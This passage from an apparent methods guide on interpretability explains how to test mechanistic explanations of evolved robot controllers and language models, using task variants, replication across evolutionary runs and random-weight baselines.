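Two mechanisms can produce the same behaviour in the world where a robot evolved and different behaviour elsewhere. Suppose a robot passes one junction at step 30 and turns left at the next at step 60. It may be counting junctions, or it may have a timer that makes it turn at step 60. If a researcher doubles the distances, a robot that counts will turn at the second junction, at step 120, while one with a timer will turn at the first, at step 60.

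The explanation can pass even if the robot fails in the new surroundings, as long as the explanation predicts how it fails. If an unfamiliar wall colour had stopped both robots, the test would have provided no evidence about counting.

Small changes to a task can show that an explanation is too narrow. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found with one variant of a task can reproduce a model's behaviour poorly on another. In Yavuz's two-step questions, the effect of a group of neurons carried over to rephrasings of the same question but was much weaker on other questions.

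### Analyse several evolved networks

A mechanism found in one network may be an accident of one evolutionary run. Suppose eight of ten runs succeed, and the best network has a loop on its left motor neuron. If six of the eight successful networks have a similar loop, it is typical of solutions to the task. If only the best network has one, the explanation may still be correct for that network, but it is weak evidence of how networks usually evolve to solve the task.

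A handful of networks is not much evidence. If half of all successful networks had the loop, three chosen at random would all have it 12.5% of the time. The runs may also share the loop because they all started with the same wiring, so the researcher should repeat some of them with different starting wiring.

Networks with random weights are a useful comparison. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers tried to predict whether film reviews were positive from the activity in each layer of the language model BERT. Predictions from every layer were better than guessing, but none were significantly better than those from the same layer in 100 copies of the model with random weights. Similarly, if a search for memory neurons also finds them in random controllers, finding one in an evolved controller is not evidence that the neuron stores anything.
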